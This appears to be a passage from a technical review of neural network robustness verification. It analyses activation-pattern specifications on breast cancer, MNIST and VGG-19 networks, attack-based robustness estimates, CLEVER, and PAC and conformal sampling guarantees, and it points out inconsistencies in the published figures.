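Both errors occur in the four-neuron network. Suppose the attack finds (0.55, 0.45), whose pattern is ⟨on, on, off, on⟩. This differs from the starting pattern on neurons 2, 3 and 4, so OptAdvPrune keeps ⟨*, off, on, off⟩. This is a true specification, but neuron 3 alone would be enough. It also leaves out neuron 1, which is essential because it belongs to the minimal pattern ⟨on, off, *, *⟩. A second adversarial input, (0.5, 0.5), would add neuron 1, but OptAdvPrune would then keep all four neurons.

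OptAdvPrune builds the resulting pattern so that it excludes every adversarial image that disagreed with the starting pattern. A verifier must check whether it also excludes other counterexamples. If the first pattern fails verification, OptAdvPrune can generate more adversarial images, extend the list and try again.

### Results on the breast cancer and digit networks

Geng and colleagues tested the three algorithms with Marabou on two networks. One has four layers of 32 neurons and classifies breast tumours from numerical measurements. The other is the MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons. They used a threshold of 0.95 for the tumour network and 0.99 for the MNIST network.

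| Class | Method | Required neurons | Verifier calls | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Starting pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.4% |
| | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.4% |
| | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.3% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.4% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% or 80.5% |
| | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

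Coarsen removed 70% of the requirements for the breast cancer label and 36% for the digit. The breast cancer test set is small, and the two coverage figures for it match 35 and 41 cases out of 43, an improvement of six cases.

In the 2025 version, test coverage for the digit 0 rises from 71.51% to 98.78%. The lower figure is probably a misprint, because no whole number of the 980 test images gives 71.51%. Geng and colleagues gave 80.51% in the preprint, which corresponds to 789 images and is close to the 2023 count of 775. If the preprint is right, the gain was 179 images, or 18 percentage points instead of 27. The starting figures for digits 1 and 4 have the same problem. With the preprint's values, coverage rose from 85.1% to 98.6% for digit 1 and from 80.2% to 97.5% for digit 4.

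The gain is substantial even with the correction. A unanimous vote (δ = 1) produces a pattern that covers 967 images, almost as many as Coarsen's 968, but it isn't a specification, because Marabou found an input in the 2023 experiments that fits the pattern and that the network classifies as a 7. Coarsen reached its coverage by testing which requirements it could safely remove.

The proofs may not apply to the whole pattern. The 2025 version requires them to for a pattern to count as a success. The preprint reports the same pattern sizes, but it also counts a pattern as a specification if it is robust only within a ball, and it gives no radius for its digit results. If Geng and colleagues used balls, the coverage figures overstate how many test images the proofs cover.

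The results for digits other than 0, 1 and 4 need even more caution. According to the preprint, the starting patterns for these seven digits either timed out or failed verification. Geng and colleagues nevertheless list results for all seven in 2025, but the figures for six of them repeat the preprint's figures for 0, 1 and 4, so they are not usable as evidence about those six digits.

In the digit network, most of the neurons still required after the search were in the third and fourth layers, which Geng and colleagues take as a sign that deep neurons matter more to the decision. The search order could also have contributed. In the four-neuron example, trying the early neurons first left a requirement in the second layer, while trying the late neurons first left both requirements in the first layer. Repeating the search in several random orders would show how much of this distribution across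 layers is due to the network.

### Timeouts and volumes

Each call to Marabou had a five-minute limit. When a call timed out, Coarsen restored the neuron, as it would after a counterexample. The final pattern is still sound, because every accepted change has a proof. But a neuron restored after a timeout may be unnecessary, so the pattern may not be minimal.

The starting pattern leaves 273 of the digit network's 1,024 hidden neurons free, and the final pattern leaves 544 free. Each neuron that Coarsen frees makes the input set larger and may give Marabou one more neuron to split on. Queries therefore tend to become harder during the search, and neurons tested late are more likely to stay in the pattern because of a timeout.

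Geng and colleagues don't report how many of the 480 neurons stayed for this reason. It is safe to conclude that 480 requirements are enough for a proof and that some minimal pattern has at most 480. With a better verifier, the search might remove many more. The preprint reports identical results with a limit of ten minutes instead of five, which would mean either that no decisive query finished between five and ten minutes or that one of the limits is wrong. At five minutes each, 751 calls take at most about 63 hours, while StochCoarsen's 33 calls take less than three hours.

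Geng and colleagues also estimate how much larger the regions became. Computing the exact volume is infeasible, so they approximate each region by a box. They first choose a central training image, the one whose greatest L∞ distance to the other training images in the region is smallest. Then they change one input value at a time, up and down, and use binary search to find where the image stops fitting the pattern. The product of the resulting ranges is the volume of the box.

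For the breast cancer network, Geng and colleagues report that the box grew by a factor of 58,324 for label 0 and 3,054 for label 1. The 2025 version gives 10⁵ for both, which is a fair rounding only for label 0. For the digit 0, the factor is about 10⁸. These factors are large mainly because there are so many inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and widening each pixel's range by 2.4% multiplies the volume by about 10⁸. With the 30 measurements in the breast cancer data, a factor of 58,324 corresponds to ranges about 44% wider on average.

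The box can also be a poor approximation. The method tests only points that differ from the central image in one value, so the corners of the box may lie far outside the region. In two dimensions, a diamond that reaches from −1 to 1 along both axes has an area of 2, but the method would give 4. For the corresponding shape in 30 dimensions, the estimate would be too large by a factor of about 10³². Some of this error may cancel when the method compares two patterns, but only if their regions have similar shapes. Test coverage is better evidence of a useful gain because it is measured on real images.

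### How good the attack-based estimate was

For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues had only estimates made without a verifier, so the accuracy of such estimates on the small networks matters. In the preprint, they used two methods: the attack method, Adversarial_Prune (renamed OptAdvPrune in the 2025 version), and Gradient_Search. Gradient_Search looks for signs that a neuron could change the answer. It lists a neuron as "off" if, on some image, the neuron is active, the right class leads by only a small margin, and the score is very sensitive to the neuron's output. It lists a neuron as "on" if, on some image, the neuron is inactive and the network gives the wrong answer.

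Both 43 and 61 appear as the length of the list for breast cancer label 0 because the gradient method listed 43 neurons and the attack method separately listed 61. According to the preprint, the two lists together contain 25 of the 31 neurons in Coarsen's pattern. Geng and colleagues leave the gradient method out of the 2025 results for this network and credit all 25 to the attack method. This agrees with the preprint if the gradient list added no other neurons from the pattern.

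Either way, the attack list lacks at least six of Coarsen's 31 neurons, yet Marabou proved the 61-neuron pattern on the first call. Coarsen could therefore have started from that pattern and found a specification without those six. Either the six were unnecessary and Coarsen kept them because of timeouts, or the network has more than one minimal pattern. In the second case, the attack list missed essential neurons and isn't an upper bound.

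The next table compares the lists with random lists of the same length drawn from the starting pattern. The last column is the average number of Coarsen's neurons in a random list.

| Class | Method | Neurons listed | In Coarsen's pattern | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | Attacks | 61 of 102 | 25 of 31 | 18.5 |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | Attacks | 54 of 93 | 25 of 32 | 18.6 |
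| MNIST, digit 0 | Attacks | 618 of 751 | 445 of 480 | 395 |
| MNIST, digit 0 | Gradients | 195 of 751 | 160 of 480 | 125 |

Both methods do only slightly better than chance. The attack method finds most of the neurons in Coarsen's pattern largely because it lists most of the candidate neurons. The gradient method lists fewer neurons, and 82% of them are in Coarsen's pattern, but it misses two thirds of that pattern.

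The attack method's first pattern was also not always a specification. The method needed three Marabou calls for breast cancer label 1 and between 15 and 21 for each of the three digits, so Marabou must have rejected or failed to decide the earlier patterns. The preprint gives the same list lengths without any verifier calls, so it is impossible to tell how many neurons the extra rounds added. Geng and colleagues do not report verifying the gradient method's patterns. If that method's 195-neuron pattern for the digit 0 were a specification, it would contain a minimal pattern less than half the size of Coarsen's.

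## The VGG-19 patterns: evidence, weaknesses and what a proof would need

Geng and colleagues built their VGG-19 patterns without a verifier. On the digit networks, Marabou could reject a bad pattern, and the search could then continue with more adversarial images. For VGG-19, they used the pretrained network and five of the largest ImageNet classes. The patterns cover the 8,192 hidden neurons in the fully connected layers and leave out the convolutional layers, which contain more than 99.9% of the neurons. As evidence for the patterns, Geng and colleagues report coverage of held-out photographs, heat maps and an attack test.

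### Pattern sizes and coverage

Each class had about 1,000 images for learning the pattern and 350 for testing it. Each cell below gives the number of required neurons, then the share of test images that fit the pattern.

| Class | Vote | Attacks (OptAdvPrune) | Gradients (Gradient_Search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box turtle | 1,978; 39.42% | 1,863; 39.42% | 611; 53.30% |
| Labrador retriever | 691; 39.61% | 661; 41.28% | 572; 87.01% |
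| Acorn squash | 1,003; 29.23% | 823; 25.68% | 301; 52.40% |
| Confectionery | 878; 33.84% | 845; 23.07% | 256; 44.23% |
| Stone wall | 971; 31.54% | 865; 39.61% | 260; 54.90% |

OptAdvPrune freed only 4% to 18% of the neurons in the voted patterns. Its list of neurons to keep can only grow as the attacks produce more images, so the list's length depends partly on how long the attacks ran, and calling the result "minimal" overstates it. Gradient_Search freed about 70% of the required neurons in four of the classes and 17% in the Labrador class.

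Coverage measures only how useful a pattern would be if it were true, although Geng and colleagues describe it as highlighting the patterns' "robustness as certificates". For example, a pattern with no requirements covers every image but is certainly false. Even if proved, each voted pattern would leave at least 60% of its class uncovered.

High coverage can count against a pattern. If a pattern is a true specification, the network correctly classifies every image of the class that fits the pattern, so coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy on that class. The Labrador pattern from Gradient_Search covers 87% of the test images, while VGG-19's accuracy over all ImageNet classes is about 72%. Its accuracy on Labradors may well be higher, but if it is below 87%, some of the covered photographs are counterexamples. Running the network on those photographs would check this in seconds, but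 Geng and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Figures that cannot all be right

Removing requirements from a pattern cannot lower its coverage, because every image that fit the pattern before still fits. Both pruning methods only remove requirements from the voted pattern, yet in the OptAdvPrune column coverage falls by 3.6 percentage points for acorn squash and by 10.8 for confectionery. The average over the five classes also falls, from 34.7% to 33.8%.

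The preprint has the same VGG-19 figures for these two classes, and its digit results have the same fault. Geng and colleagues report in the preprint that pruning lowered coverage from 80.51% to 71.32% for the digit 0 and from 85.11% to 76.51% for the digit 1. The main table in the 2025 version has different coverage figures for both digits, without the drops, although the pattern sizes are the same.

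The drops are therefore not limited to VGG-19. They could come from measuring the two patterns on different images, from starting with a different voted pattern, or from copying errors. The 2025 version doesn't explain them or give the voting threshold for VGG-19. The threshold must have been below 1, because a unanimous pattern fits every image that contributed to the vote, and these patterns fit only about 40% of the training images.

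In the preprint, the second class is the spiny lobster, with patterns of 1,006, 955 and 572 neurons and coverage of 39.61%, 39.61% and 87.01%. The 2025 version replaces the lobster with the Labrador retriever but changes only three of these six figures, keeping the 572 neurons and the 87.01%. Two unrelated classes are very unlikely to agree so closely, so the 87.01%, the highest coverage in the experiment, may belong to a pattern for lobsters rather than Labradors.

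In the box turtle row, 39.42% and 53.30% cannot both come from a single test set of 400 images or fewer, whether the percentages are rounded or cut off after two decimals. At least one of them must be a misprint or come from a different set of images.

The confectionery figures do fit a single test set of 260 images. They correspond to 88, 60 and 115 images if Geng and colleagues truncated the percentages to two decimals. 260 is also exactly a fifth of the 1,300 training images that most classes have in the standard ImageNet release. That release has only 50 labelled validation images per class, so a test set of 260 to 350 images must be mostly training images if it comes from that release. Geng and colleagues did not use the test photographs to find the pattern, but VGG-19's developers had probably trained the network on most of them. Coverage could be lower on photographs used for neither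 purpose.

Because of these errors, the coverage figures are only rough. The voted patterns cover about a third of a class, and those from Gradient_Search cover perhaps half. The errors don't show that the patterns are false.

### What the heat maps measure

Grad-CAM is a method for drawing a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most raise the score of a given class. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, which in VGG-19 produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 values, one for each filter. For each map A_k, it computes a weight α_k, the average effect on the class score of a small increase in the map's values. The heat map is then

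max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₅₁₂A₅₁₂).

Geng and colleagues masked every fully connected neuron outside the pattern and recomputed the weights. The heat maps hardly changed, whether they used the voted patterns or the OptAdvPrune ones. When they used the pattern of a different class, the map highlighted other parts of the photograph. They think the first result supports the robustness of the patterns, and the second suggests that patterns for different classes don't overlap.

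Much of the resemblance follows from the method. Masking neurons in the fully connected layers changes the 512 weights but leaves the maps A_k unchanged, so both heat maps combine the same A_k. The voted and OptAdvPrune patterns also share most of their neurons. And a ReLU that is off passes no gradient, so for an image that fits the pattern, the "off" requirements don't affect the heat map. Geng and colleagues say that the heat maps passed standard sanity checks, but they don't compare them with heat maps from random sets of neurons of the same size, which would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

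Even a better-controlled heat map would describe the network's behaviour only around one photograph. Robustness concerns every input that fits the pattern, and a gradient at one point does not bound the scores elsewhere. Similarly, even if two patterns highlight different parts of the same photograph, some other input could fit both.

The preprint presents this evidence more cautiously. It reports a strong correlation between the listed neurons and those that matter for interpretability, but also finds that some listed neurons contribute little to interpretability. It still calls those neurons necessary for robustness, which nobody can know without a verifier. However, it also acknowledges that Geng and colleagues could not tell whether the patterns are specifications.

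### What the attack test can show

For the attack test, Geng and colleagues selected photographs that fit the pattern for their class and that VGG-19 classifies correctly. They made 100 adversarial versions of each with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. None of these fit the pattern, for either the voted or the OptAdvPrune patterns. If they used every eligible training image, the test covered about 40,000 adversarial images per class. They describe the result as "confirming their effectiveness as safe region specifications and potential certificates".

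The OptAdvPrune half of this result may follow from the algorithm, since the pruned pattern rejects every adversarial image used in the pruning that didn't fit the voted pattern. Geng and colleagues don't say whether they tested on new adversarial images. Even if they did, new images made from the same photographs by the same attacks would probably resemble the old ones.

The rejections by the voted patterns are real evidence, but the attacks did not search for counterexamples to the patterns. PGD and Carlini–Wagner search for an image that the network misclassifies, whatever its activations. A counterexample to the pattern must be misclassified and also keep all 1,978 required neurons in the right state. Because one wrong neuron is enough for rejection, an attack that doesn't take the pattern into account will nearly always produce an image outside it, even if counterexamples exist.

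Only a small change to the attack is needed to make it look for counterexamples directly. For a wrong class k, it would maximise

F_k(x) − F_c(x) − λ · V(x),

where V(x) adds up the violations: max(0, −zᵢ) for each neuron that must be on and max(0, zᵢ) for each that must be off, with zᵢ the neuron's input. Apart from ties at zero, V(x) is 0 exactly when x fits the pattern. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours staying inside. Gradients are available for every term, so each step takes about as long as a step of ordinary PGD.

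This attack could also start from any input, because the specification covers everything that fits the pattern, even noise. Geng and colleagues searched only around photographs, and the 2025 version doesn't give the radius. There is reason for caution, because Marabou found an input to a digit network that fits the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4.

Testing photographs with harmless noise of the same size as the attacks would help to interpret the rejections. The voted pattern for box turtles already rejects about 60% of ordinary box turtle photographs, so its requirements are easy to break. If the noise also pushed most photographs out of the pattern, the rejections would be weak evidence that the pattern detects adversarial images in particular.

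Geng and colleagues also suggest using the patterns as a defence, by treating any image that doesn't fit as suspect. The attack test started with images of box turtles and checked whether altered versions left the box turtle pattern. An attacker could instead start with an image of a stone wall and alter it until the network calls it a box turtle and its activations fit the pattern. The test doesn't cover this kind of attack, and neither would a proof of robustness, which concerns only the network's answer.

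The simplest way to search for counterexamples, without any adversarial attack, is to run VGG-19 on ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images, which a GPU can do in minutes. Any image that fits the voted pattern for box turtles but that VGG-19 classifies as something else refutes the pattern. It also refutes the other two box turtle patterns, because their requirements are a subset of the voted pattern's.

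### What a proof would need

Non-ambiguity may be easy to establish, because a program can compare two patterns and look for a neuron that must be on in one and off in the other. The five classes make only ten pairs. Long patterns are likely to share many neurons. If the positions were random, the voted patterns for box turtle and acorn squash would share about 242. The Gradient_Search patterns for confectionery and stone wall would share only about eight, so a conflict between them is less certain. Geng and colleagues don't report the comparison for VGG-19.

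Robustness is much harder to prove. For box turtles, the verifier must prove 999 inequalities for every possible image whose activations fit the pattern. The problem is large because the pattern fixes only 1,978 neurons, or about one ReLU in 7,500. It leaves 6,214 neurons free in the fully connected layers and all 14,852,096 in the convolutional layers.

Free neurons are a problem only if they are unstable, and nearly all of them would be unstable here. The input is not restricted to a ball around a photograph, so every pixel can take any value. A typical filter in the first layer has both positive and negative weights, so some image patches switch it on and others switch it off. The first layer alone would therefore have about 3.2 million unstable neurons. In the VGG-16 query with one free value, by comparison, 97% of the neurons were constant.

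The pattern's requirements help the verifier, which can treat them as splits already made. β-CROWN, for example, could give each one a multiplier. But the requirements apply to the 17th and 18th hidden layers, so the verifier would have to carry their effect back through 16 convolutional and five pooling layers to narrow the set of images.

Finding a minimal pattern takes many such proofs. For box turtles, Coarsen would make one call to check the voted pattern and then one for each required neuron, or 1,979 calls in all. These would take nearly seven days at five minutes per call, or 25 days at the roughly 1,100 seconds that α,β-CROWN needed for the largest VGG-16 queries, which probably concerned very small balls. In practice Coarsen would stop much sooner. If the first call times out, it has no verified pattern to start from and returns nothing.

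The weaker form of robustness, which restricts the pattern to a small ball around one photograph, should be easier to prove. α,β-CROWN has proved such claims about VGG-16 without a pattern, and adding one only shrinks the input set. The useful cases would be balls that contain known adversarial examples, which the pattern must exclude for the proof to succeed. Such a proof would be the first for any of these patterns on VGG-19, but it would again cover only one photograph and its near copies.

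### Verifying only the last layers

The patterns involve only the fully connected layers, so a verifier could soundly ignore the rest of the network. The last pooling layer outputs 25,088 numbers, called features, and the three fully connected layers compute the scores from them. If a verifier proves that the box turtle score is highest for every possible set of features that fits the pattern, then the specification is true for every image, because every image produces some set of features. The verifier has to handle only 8,192 ReLUs this way, instead of 14.86 million.

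The drawback is that the verifier must also consider features that no image produces. A network with one input x between −1.5 and 1.5 shows the problem. Let its early layers compute two features, f₁ = max(0, x) and f₂ = max(0, −x), and let the right class lead by

2 − f₁ − f₂.

At most one of the features can be positive at a time, so the lead never falls below 0.5 and the specification is true. A verifier that analyzes only the last layer doesn't have this constraint. Even if it is given bounds of 0 and 1.5 on each feature, it must allow both to equal 1.5, where the lead is −1. This counterexample doesn't correspond to any input.

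A check on VGG-19 with no limits on the features would probably fail in this way. The features can't be negative, since they come from ReLUs, but there are about six of them for every neuron in the first fully connected layer. If that layer's weights were random, with either sign equally likely, Wendel's theorem would make it practically certain that non-negative features could produce any combination of inputs to those neurons. The first layer would then rule out nothing, and the proof would depend entirely on the pattern and the last two layers. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a reason to doubt that the check would work.

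One remedy is to compute limits on the features first. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this method to fit deep networks onto Ising machines, specialized hardware that searches for the best setting of a limited number of two-valued variables. Interval bounds or CROWN put a box around every output the early layers can produce, and the solver looks for the smallest class margin over that box using only the later layers. If that margin is positive, the proof holds for the full network, but a margin of zero or less may only mean that the box was too large.

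The method suits small balls, for which the box can be tight. But a whole activation pattern allows the full range of pixel values, and interval bounds would have to pass through all 16 convolutional layers. These bounds can widen many times over at each layer, so the resulting box would hardly restrict the features.

### Limits taken from data

Another option is to take the limits from real images and check at run time that they hold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this to a network Audi developed that computes an autonomous car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

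Nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels, so they trained a small second network to recognise it from the values of neurons close to the output. This network serves the same purpose as the activation pattern does for VGG-19. The verifier then applied mixed-integer programming to only the layers after those neurons, searching for neuron values that the small network classifies as a right-hand bend but that make the main network steer far to the left.

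Cheng and colleagues proved that this is sound if the verifier considers every value the neurons can take. They also explained why sound limits are often useless in practice. When the verifier started from every possible pixel value, it always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as unlike anything a camera would record.

They therefore recorded the values that the neurons took on the training images. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the verification that it always stays in that range. The proof holds only while every neuron stays in its range, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever one leaves it. Separate ranges were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the two-feature example above, a limit of 1.5 on f₁ + f₂ would rule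 out the impossible combination, but limits on the difference would not.

With these limits, they proved conditionally that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected a real weakness in the network. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the small network did little better than chance, probably because the layers near the output no longer carry that information. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany.

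The small network's mistakes weaken the guarantee further. If a share γ of images show a right-hand bend that the network misses, the proof doesn't cover them, so Cheng and colleagues put the strength of the claim at 1 − γ. Activation patterns avoid this problem because a program can check exactly whether an image fits a pattern, and the specification covers only the images that do.

Nobody has published such a conditional proof for the VGG-19 patterns. The verifier would assume that each of the 25,088 features stays within its range on a set of training images. For any one feature, a new image of the same kind exceeds the largest of n earlier values with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 box turtle photographs, a new one could exceed the limits on as many as 25 features on average, so most new photographs might set off the monitor. With all 1.28 million ImageNet training images,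 at most about 2% of new ImageNet images would set it off, but the ranges would be much wider and the proof harder.

The proof would be hard in either case. A free neuron in the voted pattern is one that some box turtle photographs switch on and others switch off. Any box that contains the features of all these photographs allows both states, so tighter bounds over that box can't make the neuron stable. Requiring the rest of the pattern may settle some of these neurons but could still leave several thousand truly unstable. That is far fewer than in the full network, but more than the 1,024 hidden neurons of the digit network on which Marabou proved its patterns. Whether a current GPU verifier could finish the proof is an open question, and testing it would be practical.

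### Proving the limits piece by piece

A monitor is unnecessary if a verifier can prove the limits. Assume-guarantee reasoning aims to do this by dividing the network into parts. With two parts, the verifier needs a set of intermediate values such that the first part never produces a value outside the set and the second part gives an acceptable output for every value in it. Proving both conditions proves the specification for the whole network, and the verifier never has to hold all the network's bounds in memory at once.

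In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues automate this in a framework called CoVeNN, part of the NeuralSAT project. CoVeNN generates a sequence of smaller problems and passes them to an existing verifier. An intermediate set that is too loose makes the next problem unprovable, so CoVeNN refines the sets repeatedly. Duong and colleagues report that, on 140 specifications for seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers.

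Duong and colleagues are motivated by memory limits, because networks are growing faster than GPU memory. In their slides for the paper, they even give VGG as an example of a small network that verifiers can already handle. That agrees with the VGG-16 results in the competition, but those queries, unlike the patterns, start from a single photograph.

Dividing VGG-19 before its fully connected layers would put all the pattern's requirements in the second part, which has only 8,192 ReLUs. The first part would have the other 14.85 million, and nothing would restrict its input images. A proof would need limits on the features that hold for every possible image and are still tight enough to verify the second part. Compositional methods can make that calculation fit in memory, but they can't guarantee that such limits exist. The possible images include pure noise, and if the features of a noise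 image fit the pattern for box turtles but lead to another answer, the pattern is false and no division of the network will yield a proof.

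## Estimating robustness with attacks and sampling

Anyone who can run a network of any size and compute its gradients can estimate its robustness. For a given photograph, let r* be the robust radius, the distance to the nearest counterexample. A proof over a ball of radius r shows that r* is at least r, and a counterexample at distance d shows that r* is at most d. Estimates based on sampled images or gradients can fall on either side of r*, and are most harmful when they are too high.

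An artificial network shows how several of these methods can fail at once. Let each of the 150,528 values in a photograph change by up to ε, and let u be the average change divided by ε, so that u lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the right class leads by

1 − 1,000 · max(0, u − 0.01).

The network needs only one ReLU neuron, which stays off until the photograph's average brightness rises by 1% of ε. The lead reaches zero at u = 0.011, so brightening every value by 1.1% of ε changes the answer, and r* is 0.011ε.

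### What an attack can establish

In symbols, each step of PGD is

x ← Π(x + η · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the network's error, η the step size, and Π the move back into the ball. If the attack succeeds, the distance of the image it finds is an upper bound on r*. If it fails, r* may still be anywhere. The same holds for a whole test set: accuracy under attack can only overstate the share of images that are truly robust.

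On the artificial network, the neuron is off where PGD starts, so the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change, and the attack fails at every radius up to ε. A verifier would find the counterexample immediately, because the worst case of its relaxation is the image with every value increased by ε, and the network misclassifies that image.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Counterexamples exist, but the gradients don't lead to them. The problem can arise by accident. If the right class's score before the softmax exceeds every other class's by more than about 104, the softmax probabilities of the other classes underflow to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient of the usual training loss. Multiplying a network's last layer by 1,000 can produce such gaps without changing any of its answers. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this cause of masking by working with the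 scores before the softmax.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by combining four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, starting by adding vertical stripes to the image. On the artificial network, the first set of stripes would succeed about 39% of the time, because a stripe changes many values in the same direction. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) and ran it on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

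This weakness of attacks hardly matters for an ordinarily trained VGG network, because even plain PGD finds counterexamples for nearly every photograph. It is a serious problem for the activation patterns, where the only evidence from attacks is that they failed to find counterexamples.

### CLEVER and the objection to it

CLEVER was an attempt to estimate r* from below without attacking the network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Let g(x) be the lead of the right class over one other class. If g can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, it stays positive up to a distance of g(x)/L. For L∞ distance, L is the largest value in the ball of

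|∂g/∂x₁| + |∂g/∂x₂| + … + |∂g/∂xₙ|.

L is a local Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly for a large network is as hard as verification, so CLEVER estimates it from samples:

1. Draw a batch of random images from a ball of radius R and record the largest gradient sum in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, to the recorded maxima.
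4. Use a, the upper end of the fitted distribution, as the estimate of L.

The score is then

min(g(x)/a, R),

and the smallest score over all the other classes is the estimate for the photograph. Extreme value theory is the reason for the third step, since the largest of many independent samples tends to follow one of three families of distribution, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end. Without this step, the estimate of L could never exceed the true value, so the score could only be too high. The fit can overshoot as well as undershoot, so CLEVER can err either way.

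Weng and colleagues computed robustness scores for ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet, Inception-v3 and MobileNet. The scores broadly agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed. Networks with certain defences, such as defensive distillation, also scored higher. This is weak evidence that the scores measure robustness, because Carlini and Wagner had shown a year earlier that distillation adds little robustness.

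Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. Masked gradients mislead CLEVER in the same way they mislead an attack. On the artificial network, the chance that 500 batches of 1,000 images would contain even one that switches the neuron on is about 1 in 220,000. Without one, every gradient would be zero and CLEVER would return its maximum, R, which is 91 times the true radius when R = ε.

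In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues responded by replacing a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding the input, with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The method handles masking that the evaluator knows about, but it would not help with the artificial network, which has no such step to replace, and it does not answer the general objection.

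### Ten thousand samples without a failure

Random sampling gives a real bound, but on a different quantity. Suppose that a share p of the images in a ball are counterexamples. If N images are drawn independently and uniformly, the chance that none of them is a counterexample is (1 − p)^N. With N = 10,000, this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.03%.

After 10,000 samples without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size, depth or activation functions. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% for the same bound takes only 4.6 times as many samples. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes far more, about three billion samples at 95% confidence, or about 35 days at 1,000 images per second.

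These estimates do not rule out a counterexample. Even 0.03% of the digital images in a ball of radius 4/255 can amount to more images than a 143,000-digit number can count. In the artificial network, p is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one image in 14 trillion, so the sampling bound would be correct even though the specification is false.

The gap is so wide because random changes mostly cancel out. If 150,528 values change independently and uniformly, the standard deviation of u is 1/672. The attacker can push all the values in the same direction and reach u = 1, 672 standard deviations from the mean. Real networks are not so simple, but this explanation is consistent with the earlier experiment on VGG-19, in which attacks usually succeeded and much larger random perturbations rarely did.

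The bound also depends on the distribution. Uniform noise in a ball is a reasonable model of some sensor faults but a poor model of an attacker. For an activation pattern, choosing a distribution is difficult because nobody has a simple way to sample evenly from all the images that fit the pattern. New photographs are the obvious substitute. About 140 of the 350 box turtle test photographs fit the voted VGG-19 pattern. If VGG-19 classified all of them correctly, the error rate on similar photographs that fit would be below about 2.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound would apply only to photographs of box turtles, whereas the specification covers every possible image.

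The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the attack test by Geng and colleagues. None of the roughly 40,000 adversarial images per class fit the pattern, but the researchers made 100 images from each photograph, and those 100 are not independent. Counting the roughly 400 photographs instead gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the share of photographs for which these attacks would produce a fitting image. Treating all the images as independent would put the rate below 0.0075%. Even the 0.75% limit is optimistic, because the same photographs had helped to determine the pattern.

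### PAC and conformal guarantees

The result for 10,000 samples is the simplest example of a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence and "approximately" to the 0.03% of inputs that may fail. Some PAC methods also learn a simple model of the network by fitting a linear function to the lead on sampled images. They record the largest error λ and calculate the function's minimum over the ball. If the minimum exceeds λ, the network gives the right answer on all but a small share η of the ball, with confidence 1 − δ.

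For a fit with d unknowns, a standard result from optimisation with random constraints gives a sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + d).

With one coefficient for each of the 150,528 values, an η of 1% and 95% confidence, this requires about 30 million samples. Plain sampling needs about 300 for the same statement. The extra samples can still be worthwhile because the linear model gives an estimate of where in the ball the lead is smallest, and an attack can start there. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepPAC, which takes this approach with fewer coefficients.

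Conformal inference bounds the network's outputs without fitting a model of a fixed form. It gives each of m sampled images a score, such as the distance between the network's output and a predicted value, and sorts the scores. A new image drawn the same way has a score no higher than the ℓ-th smallest with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1). The share of images with scores below that limit depends on the samples and follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, from which we can calculate a confidence level.

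If the score is the lead with its sign reversed and ℓ = m, the limit is the smallest lead in the sample. The confidence that at most a share η of images have a smaller lead is then 1 − (1 − η)^m, the same formula as for a sample with no failures. Conformal inference therefore adds nothing to plain sampling for a yes-or-no robustness question, but it can enclose a network's outputs in a set, whatever the network's design.

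*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi and Sasaki, 2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for segmentation networks, which have many outputs because they assign a class to every pixel of an image. Earlier probabilistic methods gave bounds too loose to be of much use on these networks. The paper adds a component called a clipping block and reports much tighter guarantees on street scenes and medical images. A related NeurIPS 2025 paper by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues is the basis for the probabilistic mode of the verifier NNV.

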